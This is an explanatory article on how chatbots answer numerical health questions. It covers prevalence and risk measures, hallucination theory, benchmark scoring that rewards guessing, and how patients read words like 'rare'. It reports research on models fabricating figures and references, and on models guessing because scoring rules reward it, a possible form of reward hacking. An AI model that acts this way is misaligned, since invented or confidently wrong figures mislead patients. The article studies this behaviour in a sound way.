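# Vague Answers and Wrong Figures: How Language Models Respond to Quantitative Biomedical Questions

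## Asking a chatbot for a biomedical number

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let anyone ask one questions in ordinary language. Many health questions ask for a number, such as how common a disease is, how often a drug causes a side effect, or how many cases a test catches. A chatbot sometimes answers these quantitative questions with a figure, which may be right or wrong, and sometimes with a phrase such as "relatively rare".

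Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How common is diabetes among US adults?" *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) reports that 15.8% of adults aged 20 and over had diabetes between August 2021 and August 2023. A published figure like this, with its source, population and year, is the reference value for checking a reply. The replies below are invented.

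| Reply | Kind |
|---|---|
| "About 15.8% of US adults have diabetes." | Correct figure |
| "About 25% of US adults have diabetes." | Wrong figure |
| "Between 14% and 17%." | Range |
| "Diabetes is quite common among US adults." | Vague answer |
| "I think it's around 16%, but I'm not certain." | Hedged figure |
| "I don't have reliable data on that." | Abstention |

A figure is wrong when it falls outside a chosen tolerance around the reference value. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*, accepted answers within 10% of their benchmark. If that margin is relative, it would admit anything from 14.2% to 17.4% here. A vague answer describes the quantity in words, with no number or range. Words like "common" and "rare" are verbal probability terms. European drug labelling ties them to fixed frequency bands for side effects, but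 everyday usage does not. An abstention gives no answer. It may be a refusal, an "I don't know" or a request for clarification ("Do you mean type 2?").

Hedging expresses doubt about a claim, while vagueness is a lack of precision. "I think it's 15.8%" is hedged but gives a figure to one decimal place. "Diabetes is common" expresses no doubt but gives no number, and "it may be fairly common" is both hedged and vague. A range has coarser granularity than a single figure, but a reader can still check it against the reference value.

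The difference affects how researchers count errors. A false statement from a language model is usually called a "hallucination", but Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) point out in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that the field has no settled definition. Their own definition covers only statements "presented without qualifying language", and one of their examples of qualifying language is advice to consult a healthcare provider. The wrong figure in "25% of US adults have diabetes, but do talk to your doctor" might therefore not count as a hallucination under their definition.

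Abstentions also complicate scoring. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its answer rate is 60%. Its error rate among answers given, also called selective risk, is 15 out of 60, or 25%. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical vs. Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, Levy and colleagues, 2024) excludes "I do not know" replies from its accuracy score, so it would give this model 75%. Zhu and colleagues divide by all replies, so they would give it 45%. They also sort replies into correct, somewhat correct, incorrect and unanswered, which leaves no obvious place for an answer like "fairly common". Ranges and stated confidence need other measures. Interval coverage is the share of a model's ranges that contain the true value. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated,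 about 80 of every 100 answers it marks "80% sure" are right.

### Prevalence, incidence, absolute risk and sensitivity

Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time. If 150 of a town's 1,000 adults have diabetes, the prevalence is 15%. Incidence is the rate at which new cases occur. If 5 of the other 850 adults develop diabetes over the next year, the incidence is 5 in 850, or 5.9 per 1,000 a year.

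The real figures are similar to the town's. The *National Diabetes Statistics Report* from CDC, the US public health agency, gives a prevalence of 14.7% among adults aged 18 and over and an incidence of 5.9 new diagnoses per 1,000 adults in 2021. Prevalence is about 25 times incidence because people live with diabetes for many years. If a model answered the opening question with "about 0.6%", its figure would be roughly right for incidence but far too low for prevalence.

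*Summary of Epidemiologic Measures of Occurrence* (Ricchetti-Masterson, Lopes and Yeatts, 2013) divides incidence into risk and rate. In an exercise from the University of Washington's *Measures of Disease* (2009), 80 schoolchildren without measles antibodies are followed for a total of 125 person-months, and 10 acquire the antibodies. The risk is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, while the rate is 10 per 125 person-months, or 8 per 100 person-months.

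That second number is an absolute risk, the proportion of people without the outcome at the start who go on to have it within a stated period. Questions about side effects usually call for an absolute risk. If 20 of 2,000 people who take a drug for a year develop a rash, compared with 10 of 2,000 who take a placebo, the absolute risk on the drug is 1%. News reports might instead give the relative risk, which is the ratio of the two risks. Here it is 2, meaning that the drug doubles the risk of a rash.

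Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive for it. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. The sensitivity is then 90%. If 90 of the 900 healthy people also test positive, only half of the people who test positive have the disease. That 50% is the test's positive predictive value, and a reply that gives it instead of the sensitivity is off by 40 percentage points. Researchers also use "sensitivity" for symptoms, where it means the proportion of patients with a disorder who show a given sign. Avnat and colleagues assembled 105,222 questions, 70% of which are about sensitivity.

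### One question, several correct answers

The opening question has other defensible answers besides 15.8%. The table lists that figure alongside others from CDC and from the American Diabetes Association's *Statistics About Diabetes*, which draws on CDC's data.

| Figure | Population | What counts as a case | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | Aged 20+ | Diagnosed and undiagnosed | Aug 2021–Aug 2023 | Gwira and colleagues |
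| 14.3% | Aged 20+, age-adjusted | Diagnosed and undiagnosed | Aug 2021–Aug 2023 | Gwira and colleagues |
| 11.3% | Aged 20+ | Diagnosed only | Aug 2021–Aug 2023 | Gwira and colleagues |
| 14.7% | Aged 18+ | Diagnosed and undiagnosed | 2017–Mar 2020 | CDC |
| 11.6% | All ages | Diagnosed and undiagnosed | 2021 | CDC |
| 8.9% | All ages | Diagnosed only | 2021 | CDC |
| 12% | All ages | Diagnosed and undiagnosed | 2023 | American Diabetes Association |

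Diabetes prevalence figures depend heavily on how cases are defined. Gwira and colleagues count people as diagnosed if they report that a health professional has told them they have diabetes, and as undiagnosed if they report no such diagnosis but their blood glucose or haemoglobin A1c (a marker of average glucose) passes a set threshold. A survey without blood tests misses the second group, which is 4.5% of adults. Age matters even more, with prevalence rising from 3.6% at ages 20 to 39 to 27.3% at 60 and over. Age adjustment reweights the results to a standard age mix, here that of the US population in 2000, so that an ageing population does not by itself raise the figure.

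CDC's 14.7% is also subject to sampling error, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 16.4%. Analyses of the same survey over the same months can also yield different numbers. For 2017 to March 2020, CDC reports an age-adjusted prevalence of 13.2%, while Gwira and colleagues report 14.8%. The minimum ages in the two analyses differ by two years, which can explain only a little of the gap. Different handling of the laboratory values may explain more.

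Figures also go out of date, so a model can repeat an old number from a real source. The edition of CDC's report with 2021 data put the number of Americans with diabetes at 38.4 million, while CDC's *A U.S. Report Card* (2026) puts it at 40.1 million.

Someone who marks replies against 15.8% with a 10% margin will accept 14.3% and 14.7% but reject every other alternative in the table, though each is correct for its own population and definition. A careful question prevents most of these mismatches, and researchers can measure how much missing details raise the error rate. For example, *ProbMedTOD* (2026), a project on software that takes patient histories, uses a prompt that specifies the number of current cases per 1,000,000 adults with a given risk factor, excludes lifetime risk, and explains how to treat time-limited risk factors such as recent surgery.

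### How a chat model arrives at a figure

Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first, they adjust the model's internal settings so that it predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. The model learns which numbers are likely to follow a phrase such as "the prevalence of diabetes among US adults is", based on what followed similar words in the training text, rather than storing a table of prevalences. For diabetes, that text probably contains most of the figures above and many older ones.

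In *BioMedLM*, Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained a small model, now of historical interest, on 34.6 billion tokens of biomedical abstracts and articles from PubMed. They went through the collection more than eight times. The model could continue a research paper but was not well suited to answering questions, so they trained it further on question-and-answer pairs from health FAQ pages and Wikipedia.

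Developers of large commercial models also have people compare or score replies, then adjust the model to make the preferred kinds more likely. This affects the form of an answer (a bare figure, a cautious phrase, a referral to a doctor) as well as its content. When the trained model replies, the software usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different figures at different times.

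Many chatbots can search the web before they reply, but whether one does depends on the product, its settings and the question. Searching does not guarantee a good source. When Zhu and colleagues tested three chatbots in late 2023, Google's Bard had internet access, yet only 10 of the 109 references it supplied contained the information needed for a correct answer. Supplying reference material that included the benchmark figures helped more, raising ChatGPT-4's accuracy from 76.2% to 89.5%.

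That last experiment no longer tests recall, which means producing a published figure from what the model retains from training. Reading a number from the prompt, or calculating with it, is a separate skill. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) tested that skill in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, using 1,624 questions about patients' vital signs and supplying every measurement. One task is to calculate mean arterial pressure, which is the diastolic pressure plus a third of the difference between systolic and diastolic, or about 93 for a reading of 120/80. Most of the 17 models scored above 85% at finding a single value, but some scored below 15% on comparing or counting readings. These scores don't measure whether a model can state the prevalence of high blood pressure unaided.

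Some prompts have a model copy figures from supplied data and estimate the missing ones. The prompts in *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025) supply information about a diagnosis and a region, request the diagnosis's prevalence and incidence, and repeat the line "Numbers are mandatory." If a statistic is missing from the supplied data, the model is instructed to derive it from the prevalence and the population size. Requiring numbers discourages vague answers and abstentions but does nothing to make the figures correct, and a reader of the finished table may not be able to tell which numbers were copied and which were estimated.

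### Wrong figures and fabricated figures

Suppose a model replies that 11% of US adults have diabetes, when the reference value is 15.8%. The figure is wrong, but it is fabricated only if it has no basis in anything the model has learned, and readers can rarely tell that from the reply alone. The 11% could be the diagnosed share, the all-ages share, the total from an earlier year, or a plausible number the model made up.

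In an answer about vitamin D, BioMedLM gave the rate of deficiency in the United States as about 1 in 10 people. Bolton and colleagues call this a hallucination and give 35% as the true value. But the rate depends on the blood level chosen as the cutoff for deficiency, and neither figure is given with a cutoff. The "1 in 10" may have come from one of the health pages in the training data, or it may have no source.

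Fabricated references are easier to expose because a reader can look for them. Zhu and colleagues found that 9 of Bard's 65 distinct references did not exist; one cited a real volume and issue of the journal *Neurology* but nonexistent pages. For a percentage given without a source, the closest check is to ask again. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them.

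One method for detecting wrong answers samples about ten answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. The simplest version is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten matching answers give 0, an even split between two figures gives 0.69, and ten different figures give 2.30. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method scored 0.79 at separating wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

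For biomedical figures, this method can mislead both when the sampled answers agree and when they differ. A model that returns the same outdated prevalence every time gets an entropy of zero, so the method misses the error. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers across samples as a sign that the model has no stable belief to draw on, but they can have another cause. If ten replies about diabetes prevalence are split between 11% and 15%, the model might have no stable belief, or its training text might have included both the diagnosed and the total figure.

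## Why models give words or guesses when they do not know a figure

A model that has not retained a figure may guess, give a vague phrase or abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed paper by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, attributes the guesses to pretraining and testing. Pretraining, the first stage of training, leaves errors on facts that follow no pattern, and the tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing at those facts. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments. Neither version explains why a model would use a phrase such as "fairly common", and there is less evidence on that.

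### Facts that appear only once in the training text

Language models learn spelling, grammar and the convention of giving incidence per 100,000 people a year well, because these patterns recur constantly in medical text. They have much less evidence for the number itself. Suppose a single registry study gives the incidence of a rare disease as 3.4 per million a year, and no other document repeats it. A model could not work out that figure from text about other diseases. If it did not learn the figure from that one study during training, it can still produce a number in the right form, but the digits will be a guess.

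Pretraining adjusts a model to match its training text. Medical documents follow "the incidence of this disease is" with a number, and seldom with "I don't know", so the model gives a number too, although it could avoid wrong figures by always answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues show that training a model to match its text in this way produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true.

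Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random false ones. Someone sorts the pile by calling a statement true whenever the model gives it more than a set probability. The proof shows that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text, and pretraining tends to make it small. The ratio is also small for a question such as "When is this person's birthday?", which has 364 wrong answers. If the sorting is no better than chance, it is wrong 50% of the time, and the minimum error rate in writing approaches 100%.

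To estimate how many facts are this hard, the researchers build on an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 200 of 1,000 incidence statements are about diseases mentioned only once, the next statement has roughly a 20% chance of being about a disease missing from the sample, and a model trained on that sample would have nothing to recall about it. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

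The full theorem subtracts corrections, which come to about one percentage point plus δ for a billion training examples and 364 wrong answers per question. For only 1,000 examples, the corrections are so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the predicted link between one-off facts and errors. *Innovation* (2026) identifies the weakest condition that implies hallucination in an earlier form of the framework.

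Incidence figures fit the theory less neatly than birthdays do. The theorem assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, but a model can learn that rare diseases affect only a few people per million. Its guess may then be wrong but of the right order of magnitude. Review articles also repeat published figures, so fewer of them appear only once in the training data. Repetition does not guarantee recall, though. Websites and CVs mention the same research articles many times, yet models have often fabricated references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

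### Why a guess outscores "I don't know"

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) work against this effort. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a guess has probability p of being right, its average score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of correctly guessing the prevalence of each of 100 diseases. If it guesses every time, it scores about 10 points and gives about 90 wrong figures. Always answering "I don't know" would avoid those wrong figures but score 0.

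A vague answer also scores nothing if the marker wants a number, so this kind of marking discourages vague answers as well as abstentions. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, it favours "September 30" over "Sometime in autumn" as the answer to a question about a date. Web search does not remove the problem, because guessing still gives a better expected score than abstaining whenever a search turns up nothing conclusive.

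The researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply that may contain factual errors gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a wrong answer.

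Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models and the 4,326 short factual questions of a benchmark called SimpleQA.

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

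Without the instruction, o4-mini would rank first on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini ranks slightly higher. The two models had about the same knowledge and differed mainly in how readily they guessed.

### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold t and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0, so the average score for a guess is

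p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected gain from guessing is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, or p > t. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Average score if p = 0.6 | If p = 0.8 | If p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
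| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer at the lowest threshold and abstain at the other two. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2; the formula and the 2026 version give 3.) The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. A student revising for a quiz might accept 0.5 for the prevalence of asthma, while a pharmacist checking the risk of a fatal reaction might want 0.9 or more.

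Kalai and colleagues tested stated penalties on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with SimpleQA. They also added a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61), which gives developers a reason to leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score (Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.46 to 0.55).

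The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 9 also means fewer than 90% of the answers given were right. If the same holds for medical figures, asking a chatbot to state a drug's risk "only if you are 90% sure" would remove some wrong figures, but the figures it still gave would be right less than 90% of the time.

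### What could favour words over figures

Other ways of scoring can favor vague answers. Suppose a checker passes any reply in which it finds no false claim. A figure with a 30% chance of being right passes about 30% of the time, while "fairly common" passes nearly every time because it has no agreed boundary and is hard to call false. A model trained against such a checker would learn to give the phrase instead of the figure. Scoring by Norman and colleagues' definition of hallucination, which exempts statements with qualifying language, would likewise reward adding a qualifier.

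Penalties for wrong answers might also lead models to give words instead of figures. Kalai and colleagues describe the ideal reply as the most useful one in which the model's confidence meets a threshold, t. A model might be 30% sure that a disease affects 3.2% of adults and 95% sure that it is uncommon. If t is 0.9, only the second statement qualifies.

Models could answer in words because the training text describes quantities in words more often than in figures. Dozens of documents may call a disease "rare" while only one gives its incidence. A model would then learn "rare" more easily than the figure because the word is repeated.

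These are inferences from how scoring and pretraining work. Kalai and colleagues sort replies into correct, wrong and abstaining, so their experiments cannot test these inferences. They call this division a "false trichotomy" and note that a model can also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question.

Developers may also train models to be cautious about medicine, which could lead them to reply with a general statement and advice to see a doctor. That too is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking discourages wrong figures, but it doesn't cover replies like "fairly common", which is neither wrong nor a full answer.

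*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged or uncertain ones. Developers use such ratings to build a reward model, a program that scores replies during training, and it learns the same preference. A preference against hedging would discourage "I think it's around 16%" but not "diabetes is common among US adults", which is confident and fluent but gives no number. To learn whether raters favour vague answers, researchers would need to show them pairs of replies that differ only in whether they use a figure or a phrase.

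### How often models guess instead of declining

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions in six domains, one of which is health. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The guess rate, which the company calls the "hallucination rate", is

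incorrect ÷ (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The guess rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, gives 5 partly correct answers and abstains on 25, its guess rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Its error rate among answers given is 10 out of 75, or 13%.

Numerical answers must match the reference value to its last significant figure. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader should mark "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. An imprecise but accurate reply lowers the guess rate because it counts only in the denominator. The grading instructions do not cover phrases such as "fairly high".

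On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guess rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of about 69%.

The 69% is calculated from the published scores. The benchmark's net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong, which is 69% of the 32% it did not get right. Asterisks in the table mark values calculated this way or from the published guess rate. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

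| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Guess rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49%* | 81% | 56%* |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22%* | 26% | 58%* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22%* | 69%* | 24%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59%* | 5%* | 11% | 7%* |

GPT-5's guess rate was about three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's, but the answers each model gave were wrong about equally often. A low guess rate therefore does not guarantee that a particular figure is right. High accuracy does not stop a model from guessing, either. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, but its guess rate was about six times Gemini 4 Carbon's. Scores on version 1.1 are not directly comparable with scores on the earlier version, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

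None of these rates is specific to medicine. Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 had the best net score on health questions in 2025. But the company's charts for individual domains show net scores relative to other models, so we can't tell from them how often a model guesses on health questions. Many of the benchmark's questions ask for a name or a date rather than a figure. The instructions also encourage models to abstain, so models may well guess more often when an ordinary user asks for a prevalence.

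### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. They say that a transformer always has to produce a next token and has no internal means of detecting when it has gone beyond what its training supports, and that rewards can change the style of its output but don't stop the fabrication. As evidence, they report that their own "Licensing Oracle" prevented all false answers. This external program checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails.

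A transformer can, however, produce the tokens "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to all others. Evidence suggests that models can tell, to some extent, when to abstain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

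The SimpleQA results also suggest that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained where it did not know the answer. When it was free to abstain, about 43% of the answers it gave were right. When told to guess, it answered roughly another 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 6 percentage points, so about one in ten of the extra guesses was right. The Licensing Oracle shows that looking figures up in a trusted source can work, which is useful for prevalences, but it does not show that other methods cannot work.

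Another objection is commercial. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing predicts that users would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, which he calls a conservative estimate based on the 2025 paper. But the paper's own figure is 20%, a hypothetical share of birthdays, and many requests to chatbots don't ask for obscure facts. Users who want a best guess could also adjust the proposed threshold, though Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state one. If Xing is right about users, vague answers might suit a chatbot company, since "relatively rare" avoids both an unwelcome "I don't know" and a figure that someone could prove wrong. This motive is speculative, and no direct evidence supports it.

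More seriously, nobody has shown that scoring causes models to guess. Kalai and colleagues showed in experiments which behaviour a scoring rule favours, but they did not train models under different rules. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, therefore treats "rewards favor answering" as a hypothesis. It calls for experiments that assign rewards at random and measure hallucination, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions. Such experiments could also count vague answers.

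The closest existing test concerns fabricated citations. In a preregistered study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some only pretrained and others trained further. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before the later stages of training to 56.7% after them. Asking for citations also sharply raised fabrication in the further-trained models, in all three fields, but not in the pretrained ones.

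Naboulsi predicted that the later training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, but this pattern did not appear. He concludes that rewards are "possibly, but not proven" the cause, because the models may have been following the instruction to supply citations. Similarly, a prompt such as "Numbers are mandatory" could produce wrong figures just because the model complies, whatever its training rewarded.

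## What "rare" and "common" mean when a model says them

When a chatbot calls a side effect "rare", the reader has to guess how often it occurs. On European drug labels, the word means fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Patients take it to mean about 1 in 10 on average, and four chatbots tested in 2025 put it at about 1 in 24.

### The European scale for side effects

The European Commission's *A Guideline on Summary of Product Characteristics (SmPC)* (2009) gives drug companies five terms for the frequency of a side effect.

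| Term | Share of patients who have the effect | Per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 1,000 or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 |

A frequency on the boundary between two bands belongs to the more frequent one, so an effect in exactly 1% of patients is "common". If the available data are not enough to estimate the frequency, companies write "not known", which is equivalent to abstaining. They are not supposed to use vague statements such as "adverse reactions are normally rare".

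Companies choose the band from the share of patients on the drug who had the effect, without subtracting the share who had it on a placebo. The rash in the earlier example affected 1% of people on the drug and 0.5% on the placebo, so it counts as "common", although the difference of 0.5% would be "uncommon". If sources give different frequencies, companies normally use the highest.

"Rare" can describe a reaction that nobody had in the trials. If doctors report a reaction after a drug goes on sale, and none of the 3,600 people in its trials had it, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about 3 ÷ 3,600, or 1 in 1,200. The Commission's worst-case rule then puts the reaction in the "rare" band. A chatbot that repeats "rare" from that label is giving a category based on an upper limit, and the true frequency could be far lower.

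The scale covers only side effects. For diseases, Vanderbilt Health cites a US National Institutes of Health definition that counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans at any one time, or fewer than about 1 in 1,650. Applying the European scale to diseases can give odd results. Diabetes affects 15.8% of US adults, so it would be "very common", and the reply "diabetes is common" would be wrong because "common" applies only below 10%.

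### How patients read the same words

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies of how people without medical training understand words like "rare" and "common" and whether they prefer numbers. The pooled estimates were 10% for "rare", which is at least 100 times the official frequency, and 59% for "common". In two large studies with 1,053 participants in total, an average of 70% gave a figure outside the official band for the term they saw.

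Individual readings ranged from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10 to 100% for "common", so one person's "rare" can be more frequent than another's "common". "Very common" averaged 60%, barely more than "common", though the official bands for the two terms do not overlap. The seriousness of the event made less difference, with people putting a "rare" severe event at 10% and a "rare" mild one at 14%.

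The averages probably exaggerate how far a typical reader is from the official scale. Nobody can guess below zero, so a few very high guesses pull up the average for a word like "rare". The way researchers ask also matters. In one study, which Andreadis and colleagues left out of their averages, 262 women attending breast cancer follow-up could choose only from options between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. For "rare", 58% chose 1 in 10,000, within the official band. The options ruled out any answer above 1%, but the result suggests that people asked for a percentage may not think of fractions of a percent.

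### Words and numbers in patient information

Randomised trials measure more directly what a reader loses when a word replaces a number. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten trials in which people read short leaflets about a drug. Some leaflets gave the frequency of side effects in the European terms and others in numbers. Participants then estimated the chance of each effect, and those who had read words gave higher estimates at every frequency level.

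| Term in the leaflet | How much higher the estimate was with words | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 31.5 percentage points | 19.8 to 43.3 |
| Common | 35.4 points | 30.8 to 39.9 |
| Uncommon | 11.2 points | 5.7 to 16.7 |
| Rare | 10.1 points | 4.6 to 15.6 |

*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a trial with 120 patients taking statins, which appears to be one of the ten. Patients who read "common" estimated the risk at 34.2% on average, against 8.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%. Patients who saw the number for "rare" still overestimated the risk, since 2.1% is more than 20 times the top of the official "rare" band. Across the pooled trials that reported it, only 9% to 50% of people who had read a number gave the correct probability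 a few minutes later.

People given numbers instead of words also said they were more likely to take the drug. On a six-point scale, the difference was 1.45 points when the side effect was very common, 0.90 when it was common and 0.39 when it was rare. Those given numbers were about half a point more satisfied with the information. Büchter and colleagues consider these effects small to moderate. Nearly all the participants only imagined needing the drug, and two groups of British researchers ran all the trials.

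Evidence on what people expect to happen to them personally is less consistent. *A systematic review of factors associated with side-effect expectations from medical interventions* covers eight studies that compared words with numbers. Five found that words were linked to greater expectations of side effects, two had mixed results and one found no link. *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?*, a survey of adults in England, suggests that misreading the official terms (for example, taking "common" to mean 50%) had little if any effect on whether people expected side effects themselves.

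All ten trials used the words in their official sense, which most participants had no reason to know, and much of the error came from that mismatch. If a leaflet used "common" for an effect that half of patients have, the lay average of 59% would be fairly close. A chatbot's vague answer likewise misleads most when the true frequency is low. A reader who takes "diabetes is common" to mean 59% overestimates the 15.8% prevalence nearly fourfold. For a side effect that 2% of patients have, the same reading would be about 30 times too high.

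Giving a number along with the word helps. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports an experiment in which people who saw words alone gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who saw words and numbers together. The effect was large (a partial eta squared of 0.36 for the size of the estimates, meaning that the format accounted for 36% of the variation not explained by the other factors) and was larger still for low risks. But the word may do some harm even with a number beside it. Yang and colleagues report a 339-person trial in which adding a word to a numerical range raised estimates for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel it asked about, four of them significantly. "Rare (up to 1 in 1,000)" is therefore likely to be clearer than "rare", but "up to 1 in 1,000" may be clearer than either.

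Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found strong evidence that a chance seems larger when written as "1 in 10" than as "10%" or "10 in 100". A percentage alone can also leave out the population and period it describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids, recommends "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%".

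Most patients seem to want numbers. Andreadis and colleagues found 12 groups that researchers had asked about their preferences. In 10 of them, a majority (54% to 95%) preferred numbers, alone or with words. In the other two, majorities of 53% and 52% preferred words. Ancker's team, which shares members with the 2021 review's team, later examined a wider set of studies and rated the evidence on preferences as weak. People's choices seem to depend on the situation and on which formats researchers offer.

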